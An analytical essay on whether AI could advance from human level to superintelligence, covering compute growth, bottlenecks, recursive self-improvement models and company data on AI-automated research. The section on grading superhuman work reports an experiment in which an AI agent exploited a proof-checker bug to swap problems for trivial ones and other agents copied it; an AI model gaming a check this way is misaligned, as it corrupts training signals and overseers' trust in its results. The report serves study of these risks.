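Newer estimates of chip supply are somewhat lower. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This figure includes better hardware as well as higher spending, so it should be compared with 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that period includes a surge in 2023. The most recent figure, from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, is 2.6-fold, which suggests that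 the current rate is closer to 2.5 than to 3.3.

Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. Ho and colleagues, whose December 2025 work Genewein and colleagues cite, estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Anthropic's experience also suggests that algorithms are improving quickly. Kaplan believes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's December post. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in any single training run. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, reinforcement learning and producing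 training data all need a lot of it.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate by Genewein and colleagues | 1.5 × 2.5 × 3, rounded to 10 | 10 billion |
| Recent chip growth, same algorithmic progress | 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 | About 560 million |
| Recent chip growth, faster algorithmic progress | 2.5 × 6 = 15 | About 580 billion |
| No growth in spending | 1.5 × 3, rounded to 4 | About 1 million |
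| No growth in spending and no algorithmic progress | 1.5 | About 58 |

Spending is the factor least likely to keep growing for ten years. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. If that grew only 2.5-fold a year, it would approach $10 trillion a year after six years. After ten, it would be around $380 trillion, about three times the size of today's world economy. More realistically, effective compute might grow tenfold a year for five years and then fourfold a year for another five, which would multiply it by about 100 million.

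The factors also depend on one another. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help mainly in large training runs. In an example with invented numbers, one technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but quadruples the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger. If spending stopped growing, algorithmic progress might slow as well, and even the million-fold figure could be too high. Davidson expects this effect to be small, given how AI companies probably measure progress.

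Even so, all but the last row of the table leave room for a vast increase in the amount of AI. With costs falling fourfold a year, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $15,000 in eight years and just under $1,000 in ten. Prices have recently fallen even faster. *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October 2026 (Stewart) describes Epoch AI research which found that the price of a given level of performance is dropping faster for AI than it did for any other transformative technology. Stewart's upper estimate is that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. But customers will compete for the same chips, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

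The arithmetic is much less useful for predicting how intelligent the best systems will be. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much computation developers need to reach a level of performance that AI has already reached. Nobody knows how much more capable extra computation will make the best systems. If every tenfold increase adds the same amount of ability, exponential growth in computation will produce only steady progress. Growth in effective compute is therefore strong evidence that there will be many copies of any human-level system, but weaker evidence that AI will keep getting more intelligent.

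### Why the first AGI will exceed people in many fields

In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. This problem, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, had been open since the late 1970s. Genewein and colleagues give several other recent examples. AI has proved that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. It has translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and it has found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them. But AI systems are still weak at learning continually from experience and at planning reliably, both of which most people do every day.

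If progress continues roughly as it has, the last abilities an AI needs to qualify as AGI will be ones that lag now. By the time AI gains them, it will have been better than any human mathematician at some kinds of mathematics for some time, and there is no reason to expect it to get worse. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks. A system only at human level in everything would be harder to build, because its developers would have to hold back its strengths while they worked on its weaknesses.

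AI has already passed human level in some fields but not in others, so it is misleading to picture it reaching human level and then either stopping or moving on. But progress in one field guarantees little in another. Superintelligence requires superhuman ability in almost every field, and whatever makes AI slow to learn planning might keep it mediocre at planning for a long time. Mathematics may have come early partly because a computer can check a proof, whereas it can take months to find out whether a plan worked. AI could remain far above people in fields where results are easy to check and close to them elsewhere.

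### Seven possible bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues identify seven obstacles between AGI and ASI, each with something that might counter it. They consider it an open research question how far each counter would offset its obstacle.

| Bottleneck | How it could slow AI | What could counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good new text, perhaps this decade | Simulations, and data that AI generates through practice or longer reasoning |
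| Money and resources | Investment, chips and energy cannot grow fast enough | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency, large-scale construction |
| Limits of neural networks | Large trained networks are not enough even for AGI | New components or a new approach, perhaps found with help from AI |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort once the easy ideas are gone | More capable and more efficient AI researchers |
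| Human concepts | AI trained on human ideas cannot form new ones | Groups of AI systems; learning directly from the world |
| Grading | Nobody can measure general ability above human level | AI that creates tests or helps people to judge answers |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Commercial and international competition |

Most of these obstacles could stop AI progress at any level of ability. A shortage of electricity might stop it below human level or far above, and would stop it at human level only by coincidence. The limits of neural networks are a better reason to doubt that AGI will arrive soon than to expect progress to end once it does, because a developer that had built AGI would have shown that its method, with any additions it needed, could get that far.

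Three of the obstacles are more closely tied to human ability. Much of the data comes from people, the concepts in it are human ones, and people do much of the grading. The data problem seems the easiest of the three to overcome. Models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving and can get worse. But a model that spends extra time on a problem can produce a better answer than its immediate one, and its developers can train the next model on the better answers. AlphaZero improved in much the same way. Simulated environments, in which AI agents learn by acting, can supply more data if there is enough computing power to run them.

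### Diminishing returns

Research usually gets harder as a field matures. Bloom and colleagues, cited by Genewein and colleagues, estimate that keeping computer chips improving at the same rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If AI research follows this pattern, progress beyond a human-level system could be slow and costly for many years.

The reply is that AI researchers would be much easier to add than human ones. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within about 15 months. That growth includes higher spending, but even with a constant budget and fourfold annual growth, the increase would take about two years, still far less than the decades over which the number of human chip researchers grew. However, this increases only the amount of thinking. AI researchers would still have to run experiments, many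 of which need large amounts of computing power, and they could not build a chip factory much faster.

Evidence from 2026 does not settle the matter. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's models have improved at text prediction four to ten times as fast since the start of the year as they did from 2022 to 2025. Progress on measures of what the models can do has not sped up nearly as much. This could be a sign of diminishing returns, but researchers disagree about what it means. But 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 186.3 on the company's index in November, 6.9 points more than Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.1 had scored 4.7 points more than Fable 5.

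METR also examined Anthropic's research from inside the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and METR saw no strong diminishing returns. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning in full. Together, these reports make it unlikely that AI had reached a plateau by late 2026, but they cannot rule out a later one.

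### Dependence on human concepts

Alexander Lerchner, one of the Google DeepMind researchers behind *From AGI to ASI*, has proposed that AI trained on human writing may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts. The paper gives the example of a model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only scientific knowledge from before Newton. Such a model seems very unlikely to work out general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. People developed those ideas over centuries by observing the world and testing their guesses. If AI cannot do the same, it may master everything people know without getting far beyond it, and its rapid progress on tests would be a poor guide to its later progress.

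Recent mathematical proofs are only a partial answer. They show that AI can find arguments that people had missed for decades, but the problems and most of the concepts came from people. Genewein and colleagues make a similar judgement about earlier successes, including the move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised expert commentators in 2016. They regard these as creative work within an existing framework, and see inventing a new framework, as the founders of quantum theory did, as a further step. In 2025, Demis Hassabis proposed a test for this, asking whether an AI with only the information available to Einstein could come up with general relativity. He said that no system could do so then.

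Dependence on human concepts would limit a group of AI systems less than a single one. Most research in any year uses existing concepts, so a very large, fast group could do a great deal of it without inventing new ones. Systems that learn by interacting with the world might also form concepts of their own. They would then have to test their ideas in experiments, and chemical reactions and biological processes take time however fast the systems think. This dependence is thus a serious reason to think that AI might advance at the pace of laboratory science, but a much weaker reason to think that it would stop at human level.

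### The difficulty of grading superhuman work

To improve a system, developers need to know which of its answers are better. In chess the result of the game settles this, and in much of mathematics a proof checker does. No comparable test exists for general intelligence above human level. People may be unable to judge the work, and even where they can, they are too slow to grade millions of answers.

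A poor test can do more harm than none. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and many of the others copied the trick. Training on those scores would have rewarded cheating. Some agents, without being told to, pointed out the cheating to the others, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

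The objectors' behaviour offers some support for using AI to supervise AI, but they could not stop the cheating because they had no power to punish it or call in the experimenters. Other proposals include competitive games, in which opponents get harder as the system improves, and open-ended goals such as scientific discovery, for which feedback is slow. None of these yet gives a fast and reliable measure of general ability. Of the seven bottlenecks, this one seems the most likely to take effect near human level, because that is where human judgement begins to fail. But it would take effect field by field, and would leave mathematics and much of programming largely unaffected.

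### Sustained growth and "normal technology"

Two broader objections concern how fast AI would advance and how much it would matter. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that predictions of an intelligence explosion rest on implausible assumptions about growth. Genewein and colleagues agree that long-lasting acceleration is a strong assumption, and note that growth in finite systems usually slows and levels off. This is a problem for Good's explosion and for the "soon" in Chalmers's second and third steps. But AI could pass human level through steady or even slowing growth, provided it did not level off too early. Growth has to level off eventually, and Thorstad's argument does not imply that it will do so at the ability of a typical person.

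Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet, which will change the world gradually as people and institutions adapt. Much of their case is about adoption and could be right even if superintelligence existed, since a hospital might take years to approve a new treatment however clever its inventor. They also doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people at tasks such as forecasting elections, where chance limits how well anyone can do. This bears on whether human-level AI is a stopping point, because the strictest definitions of ASI require it to do better than experts in virtually every field.

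Genewein and colleagues accept such limits. Even an ASI could not predict the weather far ahead or play provably perfect chess, since both would take an impossible amount of measurement or computation. But chess programs beat every human player without being perfect. People are probably close to the limit in some fields and far below it in others, and the proofs of 2026 suggest that they are far below it in mathematics.

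None of these objections identifies a technical barrier that would keep AI at human level in general. The case for going further is strongest for large groups of fast copies, which would need computing power and good organisation but no member more intelligent than a human expert. It is weaker for a single system that could outthink whole research fields on every subject, because that may require concepts and grading methods that nobody has yet found. Both appear possible, but there is no reliable way to estimate how far above human ability either would level off.

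## What happens when AI does AI research

Of the four routes beyond human-level AI, recursive self-improvement could do the most to bring superintelligence closer, because each advance might help produce the next one sooner. AI companies already use AI in their research. For example, a researcher has an idea for a better training method, AI agents write the code and run small experiments, and if the method works, the company uses it in its next model. Better methods make the software more efficient, so the company can run more agents on the same chips or train more capable ones. It then uses these agents for the next round of research.

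The next round may or may not take less time. The company can do more research than before, but it has already found the easiest improvements.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that people use "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost all technologies, and others only to a technology that has fully automated that improvement. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask whether acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up without more staff, chips or other outside inputs. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that would become infinite in a finite time. Full automation guarantees neither, because a company could hand all its research to AI and still see progress slow down if each improvement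 were sufficiently harder to find than the last.

### A model of the loop

The economist Charles Jones published a widely used model of research in 1995. For AI software, it looks like this:

(dA/dt)/A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of the software, measured by how little computation it needs to reach a given performance, and the left-hand side is its growth rate. R is the amount of research and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra research helps. If λ were 1, doubling the research would double the growth rate, but λ is usually lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. At β = 0.5, software that is four times as efficient improves half as fast for the same amount of research.

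While people do the research, R does not depend directly on A, and growth slows down unless companies keep adding researchers. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A:

(dA/dt)/A = c′ · A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β (λ/β > 1). Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, this factor is 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93. With λ = 0.35 and the same β, it is 2^0.15, or about 1.11. The table shows both cases, assuming the first doubling takes six months.

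| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.35, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| λ/β | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Second doubling | 5.6 months | 6.7 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 15.3 months |
| Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 3.7 years | 8.3 years |
| In the long run | Infinite growth after 7.5 years | Growth gets slower and slower |

No real system can grow infinitely, so the model must break down before 7.5 years. The two cases are also hard to tell apart at first. After two years, the software has doubled about four and a half times in one case and three and a half times in the other, and estimates of algorithmic progress differ by more than that.

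### Estimates of λ/β

Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β from past growth. If software has improved at a steady rate, the growth in research must have just offset the increasing difficulty, and λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (Forethought, 2025), used this approach. They measured software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science, and measured research effort by the number of human researchers. They found that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts the ratio above 1. In that case, the first AI that can fully automate AI development might produce far more advanced systems within months, using the same chips.

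This evidence is weaker than it may seem. A related Forethought piece, *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, puts the chance that software improvements alone would sustain acceleration at only about 50%. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, extends the earlier analysis by modelling the initial speed-up and how far software is from its limits. But both analyses rely heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so they are not independent.

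Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples each year, as do the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments. Their ratio is therefore ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, on the borderline between acceleration and slowdown. They also list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 2.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at frontier scale, to tenfold a year, for the whole development process. If research inputs still tripled, these rates would give ratios of 0.83 and 2.1. The past record therefore fits acceleration and slowdown about equally well.

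### Compute as a bottleneck

Estimates that count only researchers may also credit them with progress that came from running more experiments, since AI companies were buying far more chips at the same time. If AI labour suddenly multiplied while the number of chips stayed the same, the new researchers might have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) production function, in which labour and compute substitute imperfectly for each other. If K is computing power for experiments, L is human and AI labour, and the two have equal weight, then:

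R = [½·K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily K and L can replace each other. At σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to R = 2KL/(K + L). If K and L both start at 1, research output, R, is also 1. With K still at 1, ten times as much labour raises output to only 1.82, and with unlimited labour it approaches 2. At λ = 0.6, doubling research output would make software improve about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6), and the growth rate would then fall again as improvements got harder to find.

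This ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |

Any elasticity below 1 limits how much progress labour alone can produce, but at 0.8 or 0.9 the limit is high enough to allow a large burst of progress before research reaches it.

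Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out the condition for explosive growth in each case. If σ is above 1, the condition is λ > β, as given earlier. If σ is exactly 1, λ is first multiplied by labour's weight in research, so if labour and compute have equal weights, λ would have to be more than twice β. If σ is below 1, growth can explode only if β is negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software advances. They consider a negative β fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

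They then tried to estimate σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Their first version compares research compute per employee with the cost of compute relative to wages. It gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace compute. Their second version counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. It gives −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour without extra experiments achieves nothing.

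The two versions give different results because they measure the price of compute differently. One uses the price of a single calculation, which fell sharply relative to researchers' pay. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute as that price fell, which suggests that they were replacing labour with it. The other uses the price of an experiment at the scale of frontier models. Those models grew so quickly that this price rose faster than pay. If companies spend a larger share on compute as it gets more expensive, they probably cannot replace it with labour.

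The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research.

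The most important question in this disagreement is whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Forethought answers the compute objection by noting that better algorithms have made experiments need less compute, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. This helps if the experiments can stay small, but not in Whitfill and Wu's second version, where the same algorithms also make frontier models more powerful and experiments have to grow to keep up. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an easy way to learn more is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

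### What else the model leaves out

The equation implies that a company can always speed up research by adding researchers. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that this cannot be right when the number of researchers is enormous. A robot factory's productivity will not double in ten minutes, however many engineers it hires, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. AI researchers would likewise have to wait for training runs, and would also have to avoid repeating one another's work.

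In Trammell's model, useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools for dividing and coordinating their work. If the tools improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, the standard result holds. If they improve somewhat more slowly, an explosion could still happen but would take longer. If they improve more slowly still, automation might raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. Nobody has measured which of these is most likely for AI research. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem to see when extra agents stop helping.

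Progress is also limited by the time it takes to train a new generation of AI, which can be months, although Forethought expects better algorithms to shorten training runs too. The equation also has no upper limit on A, while some parts of the software clearly have one. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, using the rest can at most double its speed.

Other omissions make the model underestimate the acceleration. It counts AI researchers but does not allow for each becoming more intelligent. It also keeps hardware fixed, although AI could help design better chips, and revenue from AI could pay for more of them. Forethought considers these hardware feedback loops more likely than the software loop to sustain acceleration on their own, with a chance of about 65% for better chip technology and 80% for greater chip production. They would be slower, since companies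 would have to build factories and data centres.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops in one model, where advances in one field of research help the others and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of other research produced infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as AI took over new tasks quickly enough. The simulation shows that the loops can be much stronger together than apart, but the condition on how quickly AI takes over tasks is hard to meet, and the six-year timeline depends on trends continuing far beyond anything yet observed.

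### How much AI research AI now does

Companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. The figures below for Anthropic come from the company's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, and those for OpenAI come from its *Research acceleration* (2026). *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), cites the figure for Google, which covers the whole company, not just its AI laboratory.

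| Company | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of code added to its main codebase that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Over 80% |
| Anthropic | Code added per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level |
| Google | Share of new code that AI generated, early 2026 | 50% |
| OpenAI | Median researcher's daily use of AI agents, August 2026 | Over $600 at public prices |

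The change was quick. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code. At OpenAI, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked until June 2026, but by August they ran for about three times as many hours as people worked.

AI does best at research when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another project, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.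 But people had chosen the problem and the scoring system, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

Models' ability to choose what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 points in real projects where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude, which could see how each project turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other points, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better about 20% of the time. Models are getting better at choosing next steps, but these results do not suggest that they could replace a good researcher.

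OpenAI's data show a similar pattern. Its agents now do more technical troubleshooting and monitor more training runs, and one team has stopped holding help sessions for researchers because few people came. Still, very little of the agents' output is high-level planning. Agents also need a lot of help with longer tasks. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

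### Controlled studies and surveys

A controlled study is the best way to measure how much AI speeds people up, because it compares similar work done with and without AI. METR ran one with experienced open-source programmers in early 2025 and found that AI made them slower. The result is out of date because the models of 2026 are far better, but the study is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports. Anthropic cites METR's research as evidence that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

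More recent figures come mainly from surveys. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers told METR in 2026 that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff that March, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. No controlled trial inside an AI company has yet compared one generation of models with the next.

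### Why a share of code is not a multiplier

Anthropic warns that a company whose engineers produce eight times as much code does not necessarily make progress eight times as fast. It says the number of lines measures quantity, not quality, and almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code also goes into work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do.

Even if all the code were equally useful, research would speed up less than coding, because coding is only part of research. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes them eight times as fast at it. A week's work then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 ≈ 0.56 weeks, so they get 1.78 times as much done. If coding took no time, they would still get only twice as much done. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Now suppose the chips available for experiments stay the same and the elasticity is 0.5.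 If labour and compute started out equal, research output rises 1.28-fold. With λ = 0.6, software then improves only 16% faster (1.28^0.6 ≈ 1.16).

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) finds that AI's effect on research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. The share of code AI writes is weak evidence of its productivity and no evidence of how limiting the remaining tasks are. At Anthropic, the bottleneck has already moved from writing code to reviewing it, because engineers could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. The company now has an automated reviewer check every proposed change.

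The number of tasks left to humans may also shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better software: AI does its existing research tasks more efficiently, and it becomes able to do tasks that only people could do before. When tasks depend on one another, the second effect grows in importance, because more efficient coding is of little use to a team that is waiting for someone to decide which experiment to run.

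Anthropic's figures fit this pattern. Its engineers produced eight times as much code, and its research staff reported four times as much output. But METR's October 2026 assessment found that the company's capabilities had recently advanced about twice as fast as before. These figures cover different periods. More chips also contributed to the faster progress, so AI alone probably sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two.

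### Better measures

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and of the effects. They consider test scores inadequate because most tests cover programming, set clear goals and have AI work alone, while real research has vague goals, takes a long time and depends on other projects. Some of their measures are easy to collect. For example, a company is probably automating if it shifts its research budget from staff to computing, or its chips from experiments to running AI agents. Other measures take more effort, such as software that tracks how researchers spend their time, or trials that compare people, AI, and teams of both on the same tasks.

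They recommend using the measures together. A company that lets AI make more high-stakes decisions might have good reason to trust it, but if defects in AI-written work are rising at the same time, the company may be losing control of its research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that these measures lag behind events and come with no threshold at which a company should act. It also notes that none of the measures Anthropic has reported shows whether staff still understand the research. This is a serious gap, because staff who no longer understood the research could not judge whether the other figures were good news.

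### Targets for an automated researcher

OpenAI is the only leading company with dated public targets for automating AI research. Sam Altman set two in October 2025, calling it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*).

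OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first target. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This standard is fairly modest, because people still choose the tasks and can correct the system as it works. The evidence OpenAI published fits this standard well. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards the second target, an automated researcher. That target is much harder because it requires the kind of judgement at which models still do worst.

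The other companies have made predictions instead. Chan and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis as saying in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away". In May 2026 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark's standard is higher than OpenAI's, because a system could do excellent research under supervision and still be unable to develop a new model alone.

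### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how much AI would have to help for progress to keep accelerating before full automation. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points each time its training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. With λ/β = 1, acceleration sustains itself if each additional point increases research output by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

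They then compare this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point multiplied productivity by 4^(1/16), a gain of about 9%. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough, though it was getting stronger.

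This conclusion depends on their estimate of algorithmic progress. If software efficiency improves sixfold a year instead of threefold, as Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025, and research inputs still triple, λ/β is about 1.6 and the threshold falls to around 9%, the same as the estimated gain. At tenfold a year, the threshold would be about 7%. On the other hand, the fourfold increase in productivity is probably too high, and research inputs may now be growing faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. But the 9% gain is an average, so the most recent models may have added more per point than earlier ones. AI progress was therefore probably not yet accelerating by itself in 2026, though this is far from certain.

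Crossing the threshold once also would not guarantee that progress kept accelerating. AI helps most with improvements that are quick to check, such as making existing code run faster. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computation needed for that process, training would still need half as much as before, and progress would then slow down until AI learned to improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt and think such spurts are likely. Several in a row could still take AI a long way, but with pauses between them that would last until AI could take over the next task.

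## How money and rivalry affect the decision to go further

AI companies now earn a great deal of money from systems that most people would not call AGI. In 2020, GCRI saw only hints of what it called profit-R&D synergy, but research towards AGI now produces products that sell long before AGI is built. A company with such products could keep selling and refining them without ever trying to build superintelligence. How much it would lose by stopping there depends on its expenses, its competitors and the people who control it.

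### Revenue and commitments

Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, takes these figures from the company's filing of 2 November. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because short-term computing contracts are expensive. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

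OpenAI has less revenue than Anthropic and loses far more. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, gives revenue of $10 billion for the same quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. 龙 (2026), in the Chinese news report *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, gives the figure most comparable to Anthropic's commitments. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had promised cloud companies an estimated $665 billion for computing power up to 2030.

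| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 47% | Almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Spending commitments | About $895 billion | About $665 billion (end of 2025) |
| Valuation sought in November 2026 | $1.4 trillion | $1.25 trillion |

The revenue figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. The valuations come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

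### Whether the commitments require superintelligence

Anthropic's commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If the payments were due evenly over five years, they would come to $179 billion a year, and Anthropic's revenue would pass that annual rate after three more quarters of 47% growth. Growth may well slow before then, since it fell from 144% to 47% in one quarter.

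In a July presentation to potential partners, OpenAI projected that its revenue would rise from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, and that it would spend a total of about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure over that period (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Revenue would have to grow about 77% a year. At $20 a month, the price of OpenAI's most popular paid plan, $350 billion would take almost 1.5 billion subscribers, so much of the money would have to come from businesses. But $350 billion is only about 0.3% of today's world economy, and businesses might well pay that much for AI that did a modest part of their office work as well as a typical employee.

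The valuations do not depend on superintelligence either. Fortune (2026) calculated that a company worth $2 trillion would need annual profits of $59 billion to $79 billion to match the average company in the Nasdaq 100 share index. By the same method, a company worth $1.4 trillion would need roughly $41 billion to $56 billion. Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft already earn more than that.

In the short term, a company could save money by giving up on better models. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion and spent $3.5 billion on providing its services, but its research and development cost $8.6 billion. Its operating loss was $9.3 billion, and would have been only about $0.7 billion without the research. The chips it had promised to pay for would not be wasted, because it could use them to serve customers.

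A company that stops improving its models might lose customers. OpenAI's revenue grew by only 18% in the second quarter of 2026, and it fell behind Anthropic for the first time. It recovered in the third quarter with new models, large price cuts and more emphasis on AI agents. Nobody can separate the effect of the new models from that of the price cuts, but a company that had stopped improving its models would have had only price cuts to rely on.

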